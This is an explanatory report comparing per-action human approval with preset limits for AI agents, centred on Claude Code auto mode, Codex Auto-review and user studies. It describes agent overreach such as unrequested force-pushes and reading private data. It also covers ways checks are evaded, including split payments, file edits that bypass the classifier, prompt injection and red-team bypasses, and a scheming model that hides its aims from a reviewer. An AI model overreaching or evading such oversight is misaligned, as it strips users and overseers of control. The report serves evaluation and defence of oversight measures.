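# Overseeing AI by setting risk limits in advance instead of approving each action

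## Approving each action and setting limits in advance

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to produce text and to take actions such as editing files, booking travel or moving money. Human oversight of an agent means that a person can notice when it does something wrong and stop it. One way to do this is approval, in which a person accepts or rejects each action before the agent takes it. The other is to set a limit, which is a boundary fixed in advance by a person. The agent can act within it without asking. The two methods are easy to combine, since an agent can act alone within a limit and need approval to go beyond it.

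Engineers faced the same choice decades before AI agents existed, when they automated aircraft and underwater vehicles. Much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

### One agent under five arrangements

Suppose a wholesale firm uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. The agent handles 500 invoices a day, worth about $75,000 in total, and about 50 of them exceed $500. A clerk in the accounts office oversees the agent.

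When a clerk must approve every payment, the clerk sees a name, an amount and a button, and decides each case just before the money leaves. No payment goes out without review, but the clerk sees only what is on the screen. If the agent has matched the invoice to the wrong order, or the supplier's account number changed last week, the screen still shows "Hartley Paper, $310" as usual.

The firm could use an alarm threshold of $500 instead. An alarm threshold is a value at which the software alerts a person while the process continues, so a payment of $640 goes out and the clerk gets a message about it. The clerk chooses the threshold in advance and decides how to respond after each alarm, when there may still be time to recall the payment or halt the agent. The clerk gets no alerts about the 450 smaller payments, so a fraudster who learns the threshold can repeatedly send bills for $490 without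 triggering an alarm.

A hard limit of $2,000, which a person may have set months earlier, blocks the payment whatever the agent or the clerk would prefer at that moment. The system then follows its fallback, which may be to stop, take a safer action such as holding the invoice overnight, or hand over to a person. The clerk never sees payments below the limit, and sees blocked ones only if somebody has planned a fallback that refers them to the clerk. The limit blocks a genuine $2,300 bill from the landlord as well as a fake one.

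The firm might care more about who gets the money than about how much. It could then set an operating envelope, the conditions under which a system may act on its own, that lets the agent pay any supplier on an approved list. Bills from anyone else go to the clerk. A person decides who belongs on the list, and decides again whenever the firm takes on a new supplier. The agent would still pay a bad invoice from a listed supplier, whether the supplier has billed twice for one delivery or a criminal has taken over its email.

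Finally, the firm could give the agent a monthly budget of $1.8 million, a little above its normal spending. A risk budget limits the total risk, money or activity that a series of actions can use up. The person sets it at the start of the month and doesn't see individual payments. Of the five arrangements, only this one adds the payments together. If a fault makes the agent pay every invoice twice, neither the $2,000 limit nor the list will stop the duplicates, because each is an ordinary sum going to a known supplier. The budget will stop the agent at the end of the twelfth working day, after $900,000 in duplicate payments.

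### What a limit stands for, and where it applies

The $2,000 limit should be based on a judgement about harm. Risk tolerance is how much harm, or what probability of harm, the people in charge are willing to accept. Say the firm's owner can bear to lose $100,000 a year to bad payments. Software can't apply that judgement directly, so someone has to turn it into a number that software can check. If the firm makes about 50 bad payments a year, as its past records suggest, a cap of $2,000 on each keeps the yearly loss to about $100,000 at most. But if it makes 100 bad payments next year, it can lose twice what the owner accepted even if every payment is within the limit.

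The limit also needs an enforcement point, which is something outside the agent that checks each action against the limit and can stop it. The bank's payment system could do this by rejecting any transfer above $2,000. An instruction telling the agent never to pay more than $2,000 is not an enforcement point, because the agent has to apply the rule itself and will misapply it if it misreads an amount. Even a well-enforced limit can fail if it is poorly designed. For example, an agent can get past the bank's limit by settling a $3,000 invoice in two payments of $1,500.

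### False alarms, misses and the clerk's time

A false alarm is a harmless event that the system flags. A miss is a harmful event that it lets through. With 250 working days, the firm pays 125,000 invoices a year, 50 of them bad, and the choice of alarm threshold might work out like this:

| Alarm threshold | Alarms a year | Bad payments flagged | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 37,500 | 42 | 8 | 37,458 |
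| $500 | 12,500 | 30 | 20 | 12,470 |
| $1,000 | 3,750 | 12 | 38 | 3,738 |

The figures are invented, but the pattern is general. Good and bad invoices overlap in size, so a lower threshold flags more of both and a higher one flags fewer of both. Moving the threshold trades misses for false alarms and cannot reduce the two together. For that the firm has to measure something that separates bad invoices from good ones better than size does, such as a recent change of bank account. (Nearly all the alarms are false at every threshold, simply because bad invoices are rare.)

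Each check also takes attention. At ten seconds each, 500 approvals take 83 minutes a day. If the agent refers only one payment in ten for approval, the clerk needs about 8 minutes. Alternatively, the firm could have the clerk spend the full 83 minutes on the referred invoices, which allows 100 seconds for each, long enough to open the order and compare it with the invoice. Either way, nobody reads the other 450. How much this loses depends on how carefully they were being read before, and people who face hundreds of near-identical requests tend to approve them by habit.

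### Supervisory control, consent and exception

The engineer Thomas Sheridan, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to define this kind of work. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, with particular attention to human supervision of partly autonomous machines, which is called supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defined it as an arrangement in which one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, monitor it and adjust it from time to time, while the computer closes the control loop, meaning that it senses, acts and corrects without waiting for them.

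Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into five roles: planning, teaching the machine the plan, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. A clerk who approves every payment spends the day monitoring and intervening. Setting limits in advance shifts the effort to planning and teaching, where a mistake such as a wrong figure in a spending limit can go unnoticed for months. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, points out that navigation data a pilot enters before leaving the gate may not affect the aircraft until hours into the flight, and that this delay makes errors in the data harder to catch.

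Sheridan also ranked ways of sharing control on a ten-level scale, from a machine that offers no help to one that ignores its supervisor. At the fifth level, the machine carries out its suggestion if the supervisor approves. At the sixth, it gives the supervisor a short time to veto, and at the seventh, it acts and then reports. Aviation has simpler terms for this distinction: under management by consent, the automation acts only after the pilot agrees, while under management by exception, it acts unless the pilot objects. Management by exception came from factory management. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods (1999) quote the management theorist Frederick Taylor, who in 1911 wanted managers to receive only summaries, with the unusually good and bad results pointed out.

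### How consent breaks down

Airline pilots ought to be good at approving automated actions, since they have long training and a strong interest in the outcome. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested 30 pilots qualified on the Boeing 757. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent a series of clearances (instructions about altitude, route and so on). Each descent contained one conflict that the pilot should have caught before letting the automation proceed.

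In some of the conflicts, the goal itself was faulty. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, give the example of a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. Other descent clearances were sound, but the automation did less than the pilot expected, did more, or did the task in an undesirable way.

The pilots often missed the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worst on implementation faults, which they missed most often when the automation did more than they expected. For example, Olson describes how changing the landing runway in some flight computers also deletes the altitude restrictions already entered for the descent. The pilot checks for the new runway they asked for and finds it, but nothing prompts them to check whether the restrictions remain.

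Olson and Sarter blame a combination of poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next. People check a proposal against what they expect to find, so they do not check for unexpected additions. Showing them more data does not fully solve the problem either. Olson reports that nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because it was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. In a doctoral dissertation on the same problem, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation were also associated with poor detection. The link with low trust in the automation is surprising, as one would expect distrust to make people look harder.

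For an AI agent the corresponding fault is overreach, doing more than its user asked for or authorised. Suppose the invoice agent proposes to pay Hartley Paper and, in the same step, overwrites the bank details on file. The clerk checks the name and the amount, which are both correct, and clicks yes. The clerk is also less likely to catch a fault than the pilots were, because only one invoice in 2,500 is bad, while the pilots had a conflict in every descent. However, Olson and Sarter did not have a second group of pilots fly under limits set in advance, so their experiment gives a reason to doubt approval but not, by itself, a reason to prefer limits.

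Requiring a person's consent for each action can still be useful. In a 2022 experiment, *Teammates Instead of Tools*, people identified targets with the help of drones at several levels of autonomy. They performed better, with less stress and workload, when the drone asked for their consent or acted unless they vetoed it than at the two lower levels, where they did more of the identifying themselves. Stress was slightly higher with the veto than with consent. One participant said, "I did not like not having any control and just reviewing."

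### The trouble with waiting for exceptions

Management by exception has its own weakness, which limits set in advance partly share. Dekker and Woods studied a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and air traffic controllers would step in only when something went wrong. They used a mock radar display to present an incident to four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher. An aircraft at the crossing of two streams of traffic had lost its radio, and possibly its altitude reporting, just after announcing a climb.

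One controller wanted to take charge of all the incoming aircraft at once, but another said that would be "a mad scramble". They considered controlling only the nearest aircraft, then merely broadcasting a warning, and ended by asking whether they had to do anything. Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. Early on, the supervisor has too little evidence to justify taking over, and by the time the evidence is there, it is too late to act on it. An automatic alarm doesn't solve the problem, because designers have to choose when it goes off and typically set the threshold too early or too late. The exercise was small and exploratory, with no time pressure, so it shows how the bind arises but gives little evidence of how often. Dekker and Woods propose that the machine continuously show how hard it is working to stay within bounds. For the invoice agent, a simple display of how much of its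 budget it had spent would have shown the clerk the double payments on the first day.

### Where the arrangements sit on a scale of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a newer scale with five levels, each named after the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent takes the lead. The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, such as a missing password, or needs approval for a consequential action. The approver can specify in advance which actions need approval. An observer can read a log and use an emergency off-switch. In this scheme, autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little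 autonomy.

On Feng and colleagues' scale, a clerk who approves all 500 payments is near the operator's end, despite approving each one, because the agent does nothing alone. The clerk is an approver in their sense when the agent pays known suppliers itself and sends strangers' bills to the clerk. An alarm at $500 puts the clerk between approver and observer, because the agent does not wait for an answer. If the agent has a hard limit or a monthly budget and never hands a decision to the clerk, the clerk is an observer.

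The scale, however, ranks agents only by how far they involve their users. An observer's agent that the bank stops at $2,000 therefore ranks the same as one that can empty the account. Feng and colleagues treat that difference separately, as agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on the agent's tools. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. A firm that sets limits in advance makes a similar trade when it restricts what the agent can do and, in return, stops watching each action.

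## Coding agents that stopped asking before every command

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are AI agents that write and maintain software. They read and edit a project's files and run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system. A shell command can run tests, but it can also erase a disk or publish a password. At the start of 2026, both products largely relied on asking users to approve each risky command before it ran. By the autumn, a second AI model was answering most of these requests in Claude Code, and Codex users could turn on a similar feature.

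Anthropic introduced its version, auto mode, in *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026 as a research preview for customers on the Team plan. OpenAI released its version, Auto-review, in April. On 14 August Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode for new sessions on its individual and Team plans. Aleinikov's *Claude Code Modes Compared* (2026) notes that it was the built-in default by late September, and the November edition of the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirms this for interactive sessions on every plan. Sessions that run without a user present still start in the old manual mode, as do those under Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law. In August, a Codex release described in *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) added a simple switch for handing approvals to the reviewing model.

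In both products, companies and users set some limits in advance, and a model, instead of a person, decides whether to approve actions those limits don't cover.

### Why the prompts stopped working

In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate proves little by itself, since most commands are harmless and should be approved. But the same users approve only 61% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work. A plan gives people more to disagree with, and many rejections probably concern taste rather than danger. Still, users are evidently reading the plans, and it is hard to be as confident that they are reading the prompts.

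Many users had also begun to replace approval with their own limits. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, which lets any command that matches a pattern run without asking. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed every shell command and another 43% who allowed anything that starts a general-purpose language such as Python. The second kind of rule is hardly narrower, because a Python program can delete files or contact the internet as easily as the shell can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all approval prompts switched off.

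OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues report that a sizable minority allowed all commands beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with its safeguards off.

In practice, the alternative to an automatic check was often blanket permission that a programmer had given weeks earlier to avoid the prompts, which was also a limit set in advance, but a very bad one.

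### How Claude Code decides

In auto mode, Claude Code checks each proposed action in a fixed sequence of steps and stops at the first one that decides the outcome. It starts with the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule prompts the user, and an allow rule lets the action through. While auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as a rule allowing any Python command. Narrow allow rules, such as permission to run one project's tests, still apply.

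The second step allows actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project folder. Anthropic reasons that programmers can inspect these edits later through version control, which stores earlier copies of a project's files. Protected files, including the agent's own settings and the scripts that run whenever a terminal opens, are exceptions. An agent that could freely edit those could loosen its own limits. Claude Code also asks the user the first time its file tools try to read something outside the project.

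Everything else, with a few exceptions, goes to the classifier, a separate model that decides whether to block the action. This includes most shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the machine. The classifier first answers only yes or no, and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass and run at once. If the first answer is to block, the classifier reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and its second answer stands.

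The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve a command. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker can plant instructions there that hijack an AI model (prompt injection). A separate filter scans that material and warns the agent about suspicious passages. Without the withheld information, the classifier can't always check the basis for a command. If the agent wants to cancel job "abc123", for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

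Anthropic writes the classifier's rules in ordinary English, and users can edit them. Anthropic's configuration guide divides them into four lists:

- The environment list describes which code repositories, internet domains and storage the agent may treat as its own side of the fence. By default it contains little beyond the current project and the places the project already sends its code.
- Hard-deny rules block an action even if the user asks for it. The built-in one concerns sending private data outside.
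- Soft-deny rules block destructive actions such as a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history.
- Allow exceptions cancel soft-deny rules for routine cases.

A user can also override a soft-deny rule by asking for the exact action, such as "force-push this branch". A general request like "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push.

These rules are less exact than the bank's $2,000 limit in the invoice example, because the classifier has to judge each time what counts as destructive and what the user meant, while the bank only compares two numbers. Anthropic tells administrators to write a deny rule for any action that must never run, and that rule takes effect before the classifier runs. Rules that match the text of a command also have gaps. For example, an ask rule for "git push", the command that sends code to a shared repository, does not catch a push with an extra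 option between the two words.

Claude Code approves a few actions automatically in no mode, chiefly the deletion of critical folders such as the user's home directory. In a terminal, auto mode shows the user a prompt with a two-minute countdown and refuses the command if nobody answers. (Somebody who has turned off all the other checks can turn off this one too, through a setting whose name contains the words "EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY".)

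When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and tries to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the agent asks for approval again. Because of the limit on total blocks, even scattered ones eventually bring in a person. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. Users can't change either limit.

Some of these limits have loosened since March. Claude Code originally ended an unattended run once it reached either number. By late November, according to Anthropic's documentation, it instead skipped the blocked action and kept working. The March rules also blocked the agent from sending code straight to a project's main branch, which the current defaults allow. For users who never edit the lists, Anthropic has changed the limits with each update.

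### How Codex decides

Codex relies first on a sandbox, which limits the folders a program can write to and controls whether it can reach the network. With the usual settings, the agent can read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. It doesn't need approval for anything the sandbox permits.

To go further, the agent has to submit a request. Auto-review sends that request to a second Codex agent, whose only job is to decide whether the action should run. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer sees the conversation, the relevant commands and their output, but not the first agent's private reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything. OpenAI gives its reviewer more context than Anthropic gives its classifier, but this also exposes the reviewer to text that an attacker may have written.

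If the reviewer refuses, Codex tells the first agent not to seek the same result by another route. The agent must find a safer approach or ask the user. Codex stops the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse if the policy does not allow users to override that kind of block.

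Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the process with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox permitted 9,280 of them without review. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent continued in a safer way, and after the other three it stopped to ask. A programmer approving requests by hand would have faced 720 prompts instead of three, though these ratios depend on the setup. If too many harmless requests reach the reviewer, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox's limits rather than train the reviewer to approve them.

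OpenAI (2026) gives its own settings as an example in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*. The company lets Codex write to a known development folder and contact OpenAI's own domains. It blocks pastebin.com, a public site for sharing text, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Administrators set some of these requirements centrally, and employees can't override them.

### Which decisions people still make

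| Decision | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex with Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the task is | User | User |
| Where the boundaries lie | Anthropic's defaults, plus edits by users and administrators | OpenAI's defaults, plus edits by users and administrators |
| Ordinary edits inside the project | No advance decision | No advance decision |
| Shell commands inside the project | Mostly the classifier | No advance decision if the sandbox permits them |
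| Actions outside the boundary | Mostly the classifier | Mostly the reviewer agent |
| What to do after repeated refusals | User, if present | User |

Programmers still make the decisions at the start and end of a job but have given up most of those in between. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

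Some of the customers Vorwerck interviewed don't let auto mode approve actions that would be embarrassing or expensive to undo. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all coding but returns to manual approval when Claude Code comments on a colleague's work. Chad Kunsman, of the business-software company Gusto, checks each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. At Garner Health, Evan Magnussen configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

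Human review of the finished code is shrinking as well. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) describe the team's aim as the least human review time that does not increase incidents or "reverts" (changes that later have to be undone). This aim defines a risk tolerance by results, without specifying how carefully a person must read each change.

### How often the checks are wrong

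In March, Anthropic tested its two-stage design on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions. The cautious first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But the second stage also allowed some dangerous actions that the first had caught. The miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases of overreach, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

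The 17% miss rate is about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample is also biased. It came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so it excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), the agent decides to force-push, and the classifier treats the user's request as permission to do so. Pilots in Olson and Sarter's simulator had similar trouble with automation that did more than they had asked, and the weakness remains when a model handles approval.

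OpenAI tested Auto-review mostly on invented dangers. The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run hostile code or send data out. It also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved, which is good evidence that it rarely blocks requests users would approve, but weak evidence that its decisions are right. The test counted users' approvals as correct, and OpenAI built the reviewer because users were approving requests reflexively.

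### People and the classifier on the same commands

The most direct comparison comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run, whichever button the tester pressed. The classifier judged the same commands.

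| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring each command to pass the classifier and then a person would have stopped 943 of the dangerous commands in this sample instead of 937, raising the catch rate by about half a percentage point. The testers caught only 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed, against 15% of the ones it blocked, so the cases that were hard for the classifier were apparently hard for people too.

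The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline resembles alarm fatigue in hospitals, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the people who clicked fastest.

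There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic sells the product and designed the test. The testers were probably less careful because they had no project of their own to lose, though knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful. The planted commands were "clearly dangerous" and had nothing to do with the agent's work, which suits a classifier that compares commands with the user's request. Real overreach is harder to spot, as the 17% miss rate suggests. The headline comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100%.

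Even so, 13.6% is so low that these objections are unlikely to reverse the result for routine prompts. The experiment is less informative about programmers who read every command slowly because a live database is at stake. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

### Flagged sessions and paid attackers

In May and June 2026, Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm as severe as deleting rows from a live database, without an explicit request from the user, occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in manually approved sessions at every level of severity.

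This evidence is weaker than the experiment. Nobody assigned users to a mode at random, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production work by hand. If they follow that advice, manual sessions will contain more chances to damage a live database, however well manual approval works. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in ordinary use. The grader was another AI model, which may misjudge consent in the same way as the classifier.

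Anthropic hired outside firms to test the classifier against deliberate attacks. One of them, the British AI safety company Apollo Research, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including a set Anthropic had never seen.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But even with the checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the classifier had almost nothing to prevent. The test is better evidence for OpenAI's Auto-review, which cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by more than two-thirds, from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. OpenAI had already released a newer version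 of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the figures.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) responded that he would love to believe the prompt-injection result but wanted more independent confirmation. Later in August, the security researcher Rehberger got past auto mode in most of a small number of trials, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

### Gaps that the companies acknowledge

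Neither company presents its check as a guarantee. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. It also warns that a narrow allow rule can let a destructive command through unchecked if the command starts with the permitted words but ends with something the user did not foresee. Users can choose a setting that sends all shell commands to the classifier regardless of allow rules, which adds some delay.

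Limits that users state in conversation can also be lost. If someone types "don't push", the classifier will block pushes until the user lifts the ban. But it rereads the conversation each time instead of storing the rule, so the limit can disappear if Claude Code drops that message when shortening a long conversation to save space.

The main gap in Codex's oversight is that Auto-review only checks requests to act outside the sandbox, so it misses harm done within the permitted folder. Trębacz and colleagues report that their own testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands. They add that Auto-review is not a defence against scheming, in which a model deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage within the sandbox.

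### What independent tests found

Researchers outside the companies have focused on actions the checks don't cover. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) stress-tested auto mode soon after its release, using 128 system-administration requests that were deliberately unclear about what the agent was allowed to touch. Auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions. Of 253 actions that changed something, 93 were file edits that went through without reaching the classifier, so auto mode missed every unsafe one among them. This gap limits the value of blocking dangerous commands, since an agent may be able to get the same effect by editing a file.

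Ji and colleagues chose the kind of request in which consent is hardest to judge, so their 81% figure does not predict what happens in ordinary work. The result still undermines the assumption that edits inside a project can safely be reviewed later. Version control can restore an old configuration file, but it cannot undo what a server did while using the new one.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) examined a related blind spot. The command "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but its effect depends on instructions stored in the project. It may remove a folder of leftovers in one project and the entire source code in another, and an approver that sees only the command cannot tell which will happen.

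Their remedy, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access. It then gives an AI approver a short report of what changed, which files the command read and what it tried to contact. If the approver objects, Caper restores the earlier state. Wu and colleagues compared Caper with auto mode on 682 tasks from SABER, a set of coding tasks that can easily lead to harmful mistakes, and on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly destroys a file. To measure false alarms, they paired each of the 102 with a harmless task that used the same command.

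| System | Harm on SABER tasks | Harm on hidden-damage tasks | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | n/a |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper on its own | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Wu and colleagues used a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so these are not error rates for the product that Anthropic sells. They also invented Caper, and neither set of tasks includes an attacker who knows about Caper and tries to evade it, for instance with a tool that does nothing harmful until it has left the test copy. But the second and third rows use the same agent and approving model inside the same software, so the difference between them comes from the approval method.

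Without the report of effects, Caper's approver let harm through in 17.6% of the hidden-damage tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report, those figures fell to 7.8% and 1.0%, because the approver had something better to measure. The report added only about half a second for each command that the approver allowed.

The check also has to come before the damage. Wu and colleagues tested another system, YoloFS, which shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and relies on it to undo any mistakes. On the SABER tasks, this led to slightly more harm than having no approval (21.2% against 19.7%). They attributed the result to leaks of passwords and keys, which can't be undone. They left Codex out of the comparison because its default sandbox would have let most of the harmful actions run without review.

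## Experiments comparing approval with standing rules

The broad rules that many programmers write for coding agents seem meant mainly to stop approval prompts, so they aren't evidence of how well ordinary people would set sensible limits if asked to do so before an agent started work. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with people from outside the software industry, who supervised an assistant that handled email, travel and money. Those who set limits in advance let more overreach through than those who were asked to approve each action.

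### A simulated day with an assistant

Yan recruited Americans online and analysed results from 113 of them. Each person supervised the assistant through one scripted day, with an inbox to sort in the morning, a trip to the airport in the afternoon and some leftover jobs in the evening. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were part of the task, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach: phoning the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, posting publicly that the user was travelling, reading the user's bank transactions and reading their private messages.

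The participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- 34 people approved or denied every action.
- 44 people had help from an AI model, which let eight actions run and referred ten to the person. The ten included all seven cases of overreach.
- 35 people began by writing four standing rules, which covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never". Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside the four categories and ran automatically.

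A "never" rule sets a hard limit, and an "allow" rule widens the range of actions the AI can take without approval. An "ask" rule brings back approval for each action in its category.

Yan's automatic review was much weaker than auto mode in Claude Code, because the model could refer an action to the user but could not block it. A person made the final decision on every case of overreach in that group. If the model had blocked the ten actions it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 things the user wanted done.

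### Less protection, fewer prompts

| | Approve every action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjusting for differences between actions and their order, Yan estimates that the share of overreaching actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower with standing rules than with approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than with automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from approval remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Over the seven actions, the rules let through about 1.4 more per person than approval did.

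The rules cut prompts by about 40% but did not reliably save time. The adjusted saving was 12.9 seconds, with an interval from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 seconds lost. Yan expects the saving to grow with longer use, since people write the rules once but prompts recur. That seems likely, but a two-minute session is too short to test it.

Yan assigned people to the three groups at random only at first, then recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone, which weakens the comparison. But the result holds without the later recruits. Among the 94 people from the first round, the rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than approval and 19.0 points less than automatic review, although only 16 of those people had written rules.

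### Most people chose "ask"

Of the 140 rules the 35 people wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories, so they approved actions one at a time, much like the first group.

Across the 35 people, the assistant attempted 245 acts of overreach. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 run. Each of the other 199 prompted the user for approval, and users approved 133. These made up about 90% of the 148 acts of overreach that went ahead.

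This rules out the most obvious explanation for the poor result, that people wrote careless "allow" rules and then regretted them. The decisive rules blocked twice as much overreach as they let through. The group did poorly because it approved 66.8% of overreach at the prompts, compared with 40.3% in the group asked to approve each action. If the people with rules had approved at that lower rate, their group would have blocked about 61% of overreach, almost exactly the same as the approval group.

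It is not clear why they said yes so often. Part of the difference comes from who saw the prompts. Someone who would always refuse to let an assistant read their messages could write a "never" rule and see no prompts about it, so the people still answering those prompts were more permissive. But this can't explain the overall gap, because Yan also counts the automatic blocks, and 60% of overreach still went ahead. Prompt fatigue is also an unlikely cause, since the approval group saw more prompts. Perhaps people who had just written rules relaxed because they felt they had already dealt with the risk, but this is a guess, since Yan did not ask participants for their reasons.

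Whatever the cause, the participants did not notice a problem. All three groups reported a high sense of control, with no reliable difference between them.

### Are people unwilling to commit?

Yan describes the result as a gap between having a preference and committing to it. The gap was clearest in the private-information category. Both actions in that category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without hindering the task. Ten people wrote a "never" rule, two chose "allow" and 23 chose "ask". Of those 23, 15 then let the assistant read their bank transactions and 17 let it read their private messages.

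The participants' choices are understandable. They didn't know what would happen that day, and a total ban on private information is an odd rule for an assistant that sorts email. Three of the four categories also mixed wanted and unwanted actions. A "never" rule on spending, for example, would have blocked both the lounge pass and the airport ride.

But the answers people gave before the experiment suggest that broad categories are only part of the explanation. Yan first asked everybody about two examples in each category, such as whether an assistant should post an update about them that they hadn't requested. Among the people who went on to write rules, the two answers differed in 66 cases, and 53 of those became "ask" rules, which is reasonable. In another 22 cases, the person was consistent, answering "never" to both examples or "do it automatically" to both, but only 11 of those cases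 led to the matching rule.

Participants' stated views also did not predict their later decisions well. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" to an example saw a prompt for the corresponding action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

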